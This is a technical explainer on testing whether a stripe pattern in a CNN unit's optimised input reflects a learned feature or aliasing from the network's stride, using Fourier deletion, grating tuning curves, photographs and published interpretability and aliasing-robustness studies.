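The table gives idealised predictions for the 224-pixel image with vertical stripes of period 4, assuming no jitter and at most one pooling layer before the unit. It includes a mixed explanation, in which the unit learned to detect vertical edges but the stride sets their spacing. Strength is the stripes' share of the total variation in brightness, so networks with different response sizes can be compared.

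| Control | Artefact shared by the whole layer | Learned stripes | Learned vertical edges, spacing set by the stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 new starting images | period 4, R close to 1 | period 4; R close to 1 if the unit is sensitive to position, about 0.2 if not | period 4, R close to 1 |
| 20 other units, chosen at random | period 4 in most units, in matching positions once angles are doubled | stripes in only a few units | period 4 in many units, but in different directions |
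| 20 sets of random weights | period 4 at similar strength | period 4 absent or much weaker | period 4 at similar strength, but in no consistent direction |
| Independently trained copy | period 4 in most units | stripes in the matching unit, if there is one | vertical stripes of period 4 in the matching unit, if there is one |
| First-layer stride of 3, retrained | period 3 or 6 | period close to 4 in the matching unit | vertical stripes of period 3 or 6 in the matching unit |
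| First-layer stride of 1 with L2 pooling, other weights fixed | period 4 disappears | period 4 remains | broader vertical stripes |

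## Testing whether the unit responds to the pattern

All the controls so far change how we produce the optimised input. We can also skip optimisation and record the unit's response to images we choose. These tests use only the forward pass, so unevenness in the gradient cannot affect the result.

An optimised input shows one high point of a unit's response and reveals little about the rest. The striped image could come from a unit that responds to stripes of many widths, or from one that responds only to a spacing of exactly 4 pixels. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images give a unit its highest and lowest responses is not enough to predict even whether its response to a new image will be nearer the top or the bottom of its range. The proof constructs pairs of functions that share both extremes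 but differ in between. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish how often trained networks behave this way.

### Removing the stripes from the finished image

Deleting the stripes from the finished image shows how much of the response depends on them:

1. Switch off the random shifts and other transforms, and record the unit's response to the finished image.
2. Take the Fourier transform, set the stripes' bins to zero and transform back. For vertical stripes of period 4 in a 224-pixel image, these are bin (56, 0) and its mirror image, plus (112, 0) if the stripes have sharp edges.
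3. Return to the original image and delete the same amount of power from other bins. Repeat this with about 20 random selections.
4. Compare the fall in response in step 2 with the falls in step 3.

The optimiser has adjusted every part of the image to suit the unit, so almost any deletion will lower the response. A control must therefore remove as much variance from the noise as deleting the stripes removes from the image. With the invented brightness values from earlier, the stripes contribute 0.1²/2 = 0.005 to the variance and the noise contributes 0.04, so the control must delete an eighth of the noise, or about 6,270 of the 50,176 frequency bins. A stricter control deletes only bins at the stripes' own scale, since roughly that many have periods between about 3.4 and 4.8 pixels. If the response falls from 40 to 15 without the stripes, but only to between 34 and 38 in the controls, the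 unit depends on the stripes in particular rather than on fine detail in general.

The result can also depend on what replaces the deleted part. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied a related test that deletes the pixels an explanation marks as important and measures how far the network's prediction falls. They scored more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods depended on whether the pixels were replaced with zeros, noise or a local average. Replacements that removed more information also made the images less like normal input. For the stripes, a sensible second version of the test gives the deleted bins the average strength of their neighbours and a random phase. If the two versions disagree, the size of the fall in the unit's response means little.

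A large fall shows that the response depends on the stripes, but doesn't explain why. The invented edge filter and stripe filter both lose their entire response to the stripes in step 2, although only the stripe filter is tuned to that spacing. Telling them apart requires stripes of other widths.

### Measuring a tuning curve with gratings

A grating is an image of regular stripes whose brightness follows a smooth wave:

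I(x, y) = 0.5 + a · cos(2π(x·cos α + y·sin α − d) / P)

Here a is the amplitude, P the period, α the direction (0 for vertical stripes) and d the offset in pixels. A plot of the unit's response against P is a tuning curve. The method comes from visual neuroscience. It suits these networks because, according to *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, trained first-layer units often respond most strongly to a particular orientation and spatial frequency, as neurons in the primary visual cortex do.

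For the striped example, we can start with vertical gratings of periods 3, 4, 5 and 6 at every one-pixel offset, which makes 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 18 images. All of them need the same amplitude and average brightness. The table gives the calculated responses of the two invented filters at stride 4 and an amplitude of 0.1, averaged over the map after negative totals become zero:

| Period | Stripe filter at successive offsets | Average | Edge filter at successive offsets | Average |
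|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 at all three | 0 | 0 at all three | 0 |
| 4 | 19.2, 0, 0, 0 | 4.8 | 0, 0, 6.4, 0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.0 at all five | 3.0 | 0 at all five | 0 |
| 6 | 0 at all six | 0 | 0 at all six | 0 |

When the stripes have a period of 5 pixels, windows spaced 4 pixels apart sample every possible alignment with them, so the map's average does not depend on the offset. When the period is 4 pixels, every window has the same alignment, so the average varies between zero and its maximum as the offset changes. The stride causes this variation in both filters, so the variation is not evidence against a learned detector.

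Whole-pixel periods are too coarse to show the shape of the curve. At the best alignment, the stripe filter keeps 73% of its period-4 response at period 3.5 and 83% at period 4.5. The edge filter keeps 98% and 46%, so it has a smooth peak here too. But the edge filter's peak is minor. At period 15, it responds four times as strongly as at period 4, while the stripe filter responds only about a tenth as strongly as at period 4. A smooth peak over neighbouring periods therefore suggests a learned stripe detector only if it is also the main peak across a wide range, say 2 to 32 pixels.

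In deeper units, aliasing can produce a much narrower spike, because stripes with a period of exactly 4 pixels make every first-layer map uniform, and a unit may happen to respond strongly to uniform maps. At period 4.1, the sampling points shift slowly relative to the stripes, which creates a false pattern that repeats every 164 pixels. For a unit that depends on a region 99 pixels wide, the maps are roughly uniform only when the period is between about 3.92 and 4.08. A response confined to that range suggests aliasing, although a learned detector that requires many stripes at an exact spacing could be just as selective.

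Rotating the gratings helps separate these two cases. At 45°, the stripes that line up with the sampling lattice have a period of 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 pixels instead of 4. A spike that moves from 4 to 2.83 pixels when the gratings are rotated must therefore come from the lattice. A learned detector that tolerates rotation would still spike at 4 pixels, and one that detects only vertical stripes would not respond to the rotated gratings at either period.

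Aliasing can also produce several peaks. On a lattice with stride 4, stripes with periods of 3 and 6 pixels both appear to have a period of 12 pixels. A unit that has learned to detect stripes 12 pixels apart may therefore respond to gratings with periods of 3, 6 and 12 pixels, as long as the first-layer filters let the finer ones through. Peaks at periods related in this way are better evidence of aliasing than a single peak.

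### Curves drawn for InceptionV1

The best-documented test with drawn images is in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which studied units in the classifier InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) whose optimised inputs showed curves. The researchers drew curves of many orientations and radii and recorded the units' responses. For some units, the best drawings raised the response to 24 standard deviations above its average over photographs, and these drawings matched the optimised input in orientation and curvature. When the researchers rotated photographs of curves, each unit's response rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred orientation. They also drew angles and gradually rounded them, and the response grew as the shapes became more like curves.

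This is strong evidence of learned detectors, because the responses are graded and also occur on images that were not produced by optimisation. But barely visible changes in orientation or radius sometimes moved the response by several standard deviations, and the researchers concluded that the detectors are fragile. Jagged steps in a tuning curve are therefore not enough to dismiss a detector, and averaging over offsets gives a better basis for judging the curve's shape.

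*Curve Circuits* (2021) extended the result with artificial curve units, whose weights the researchers wrote by hand following the algorithm they had found in the network. These units responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, which ties the tuning to specific weights. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, repeated the drawn-curve test on features from a sparse autoencoder. Some of these features responded to orientations that no single channel covered. Similarly, a network could spread a stripe detector over several channels, so a flat tuning curve for one channel does not show that the network lacks the detector.

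### Units that detect fine textures

Curves are much coarser than stripes 4 pixels apart, but genuine detectors of fine regular patterns also exist. The clearest example is the grid unit that Cadena and colleagues found in VGG-19 in 2018. They tested such units by optimising an image twice as wide as the region that affects the unit, so that the average response over all crops was as high as possible. They then calculated

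shift invariance = average response to the crops / average response to individually optimised images

Some units in the layer conv3_1, which Cadena and colleagues call texture detectors, responded almost as strongly to arbitrary crops as to images made for one position. The layer's cumulative stride of 4 gives 16 possible alignments with the sampling lattice, so a pattern that exploited the lattice and worked at only one alignment would score about 1/16 on this measure. The high scores therefore support the view that these units detect the texture itself.

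Other units respond to a shape at a particular place, and their response to the crops dropped substantially. One of these responds most strongly to a circular pattern with rays, but the larger image showed only a field of oriented edges. The same can happen with the channel objective, so a regular texture in an optimised input may come from a unit that detects a shape. Because early ResNet-50 units tolerate shifts far less than those in VGG-19, a uniform fine texture from one of them needs more support from tests with gratings and photographs.

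### Looking for the stripes in photographs

Gratings show what a unit can respond to, and photographs show whether it does so on ordinary input. Looking only at the photographs that excite it most can mislead. Many of the strongest images for one of the curve detectors were clocks, although the unit responds to the curve of the rim. A more reliable procedure is:

1. Run the network on a large set of photographs at its normal input size, and cut out the region behind each response.
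2. Sample regions from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest response, as Gorton did.
3. Measure the stripes in each region with the Fourier transform, or label the regions without seeing the responses.
4. Delete the stripes from the regions that contain them, and record how the response changes.

Cammarata and colleagues labelled more than 800 images for one unit. Strong responses came almost entirely from curves, but weak responses, which are far more common, often came from images with no obvious curve. When they weighted each response by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. Some of the images labelled as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves that the labeller had missed. People are likely to miss faint 4-pixel stripes too, so measuring the stripes is safer than labelling them.

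Photographs can also be easier to interpret than optimised inputs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) reports an experiment in which people had to choose which of two images would strongly excite a channel. They were right 82% of the time after seeing optimised inputs, well above the 50% expected from guessing, and 92% of the time after seeing photographs that excite the channel.

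If few photographs in the collection contain stripes of period 4, their absence from the photographs that excite the unit most is weak evidence that it doesn't respond to them. Resizing may also have erased such stripes from the photographs or added false ones, which a unit could have learned to detect. Researchers can get around the shortage by adding a faint grating of period 4 to ordinary photographs and checking whether the unit's response rises more than it does for gratings of other periods.

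### Comparing how the network processes both kinds of image

A unit could respond equally to a photograph and an optimised input, but for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues tested for this in InceptionV1 by comparing the activity that the two kinds of input produce in the layers below the unit. They used units in the last layer, each of which represents one class, so it is clear which photographs should activate them. If an optimised input for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same lower units as photographs of cats.

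For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activity for two images. They then scaled the result:

score = (r[vis] − r[diff]) / (r[same] − r[diff])

The three correlations are averages over pairs of images. r[vis] compares optimised inputs with photographs of the same class, r[same] compares photographs within a class, and r[diff] compares photographs from different classes. The score is 1 when optimised inputs resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 when they resemble them no more closely than photographs from other classes do.

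The test covered ten classes, with ten optimised inputs each, and 138 layers and sub-layers. The score stayed near 0 over the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that visualisations and photographs may differ in low-level features, but argue that a useful visualisation should match photographs in the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects.

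The result is a serious warning, but the conclusion is broader than the test supports. The test covers one network, one visualisation method and only last-layer units, whose optimised inputs must pass through every other layer. The correlation also compares activity position by position, so an optimised input that repeats a cat's eye across the whole image would correlate poorly with a photograph of one cat, even if both activated the same eye detector. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would reduce this problem.

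A smaller concern is that Geirhos and colleagues made their visualisations with Lucent. Gorton found that Lucent's version of InceptionV1 handled one type of normalisation layer differently from the original, which changed the network's behaviour significantly. The scores may therefore apply to a slightly different network, but the overall pattern need not change, because the photographs and optimised inputs presumably passed through the same version.

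Geirhos and colleagues treat a high score on the check as necessary but not sufficient, so it would not prove a visualisation reliable. They recommend running the check on every new method and using optimised inputs to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. The 2025 method by Görgün and colleagues should score better because it matches activity to that of real images. However, matching the overall distribution does not guarantee a match at each position.

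Another approach is to test optimised images on a system with different sampling. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used a network to create images that should excite particular regions of the human visual cortex, then showed them to people in a brain scanner. In four of five regions, the images made for that region produced a higher response than the other images did, though not all the differences were significant. The brain does not share the network's sampling lattice, so the images must contain more than patterns that exploit it. The experiment does not show which parts of the images mattered.

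For the striped example, the layer comparison is most useful when it scores the image before and after the stripes are deleted. If deleting them raises the score in the middle layers and barely changes the unit's response, the stripes are not part of how the network normally recognises the feature. If the score rises but the response falls, the unit responds to the stripes, but the network processes them differently from anything in the photographs, which points to aliasing.

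### When the network responds to its own sampling lattice

Aliasing is the hardest case to classify because the network does respond to the pattern. Adversarial examples show how strong this response can be. In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) give the example of a layer that measures horizontal changes in brightness with a stride of 2. An attacker adds a faint, fine pattern to the pixels that the layer samples and uses the skipped pixels to make it less noticeable. The picture looks the same to a person, but the sampled pixels form a coarse pattern and the output changes completely.

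They then modified whole networks to reduce aliasing. The changes smoothed the maps before discarding samples and also let more negative values through the step that sets them to zero. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, changed only the downsampling. Their layer takes the Fourier transform of a map, deletes every frequency too high for the smaller map, and transforms back. Both teams trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and measured accuracy under attacks that follow the gradient for many small steps, as feature visualisation does. Attack strength is the largest change to any pixel, in brightness levels out of 255:

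| Study and training | Attack strength | Accuracy of standard network | Accuracy with reduced aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, ResNet-50, normal training | no attack | 93.6% | 87.4% |
| the same | 2 | 11.7% | 61.7% |
| the same | 8 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Grabinski and colleagues, ResNet-18 variant, normal training | no attack | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| the same | 1 | 7.2% | 10.0% |
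| Grabinski and colleagues, ResNet-18 variant, trained on single-step attacks | no attack | 90.8% | 84.8% |
| the same | 8 | 0.2% | 38.4% |

The two results for normal training look contradictory, partly because Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba changed more than the downsampling. In ResNet-50, smoothing alone protected the network much less than smoothing combined with the change to negative values. Grabinski and colleagues isolate the effect of downsampling better and conclude that removing aliasing is not enough to make a network robust.

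The alias-free layer made a large difference when the network also trained on adversarial examples. Networks that train on single-step attacks often learn to resist only those and fail against stronger ones. In the experiments, aliasing increased when this happened, and the alias-free layer prevented the failure. Together, the experiments suggest that aliasing contributes to adversarial sensitivity but is not its main cause in normally trained networks.

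In Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's examples, attacks computed for networks modified to reduce aliasing also followed the edges in the photographs more closely, although their colours and textures did not improve. This suggests that gradient-based images from such networks might contain a smaller amount of meaningless fine detail, but the evidence is a few pictures judged by eye.

### Learned, architectural or both

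A unit that has learned to detect stripes 20 pixels apart may also respond to stripes 5 pixels apart if the first layer has a stride of 4, because the two patterns can look the same when sampled every 4 pixels. An optimised input with the finer stripes would raise the response just as a real feature does, so any test that measures only whether the unit responds would give a positive result.

There is a good case for calling this response learned, because it depends on weights set by training, and a unit with different weights would not respond to the same stripes. The network may also use aliased detail to classify photographs. When the two teams reduced aliasing, their normally trained networks lost some accuracy on ordinary photographs, although the loss was tiny where only the downsampling changed. Anyone predicting how the network will behave, including under attack, needs to account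 for the response whatever its origin.

The response is arguably architectural because training need never have involved the finer stripes. Any detector of 20-pixel stripes behind this first layer could also respond to them, provided the first-layer filters let them through. A reviewer's comment published with *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* calls position tolerance in convolutional networks unsurprising, because the networks' design already provides for it. By the same reasoning, a response that follows from the stride is weak evidence of what the network learned from its training images.

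This unit's response to stripes comes from both training and architecture. Training produced the preference for 20-pixel stripes, and the stride made 5-pixel stripes equivalent to them. Reporting that the unit "detects 5-pixel stripes" would be misleading, but dismissing those stripes as noise would miss a real weakness. The unit is better described as a detector of broad stripes that fine stripes can also trigger through aliasing.

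The label should change to "learned" if the unit uses the fine pattern on ordinary input, even though the signal arrives through aliasing. If photographs with 5-pixel stripes excite the unit, and deleting those stripes lowers both its response and the network's accuracy on such photographs, then training would have favoured keeping the response. Retraining with a different stride is a further check. With a stride of 3, stripes about 3.5 pixels apart would alias to the 20-pixel pattern, so an aliased response should move from 5 pixels to about 3.5, while a detector that training had tuned to 5-pixel stripes should stay close to 5.
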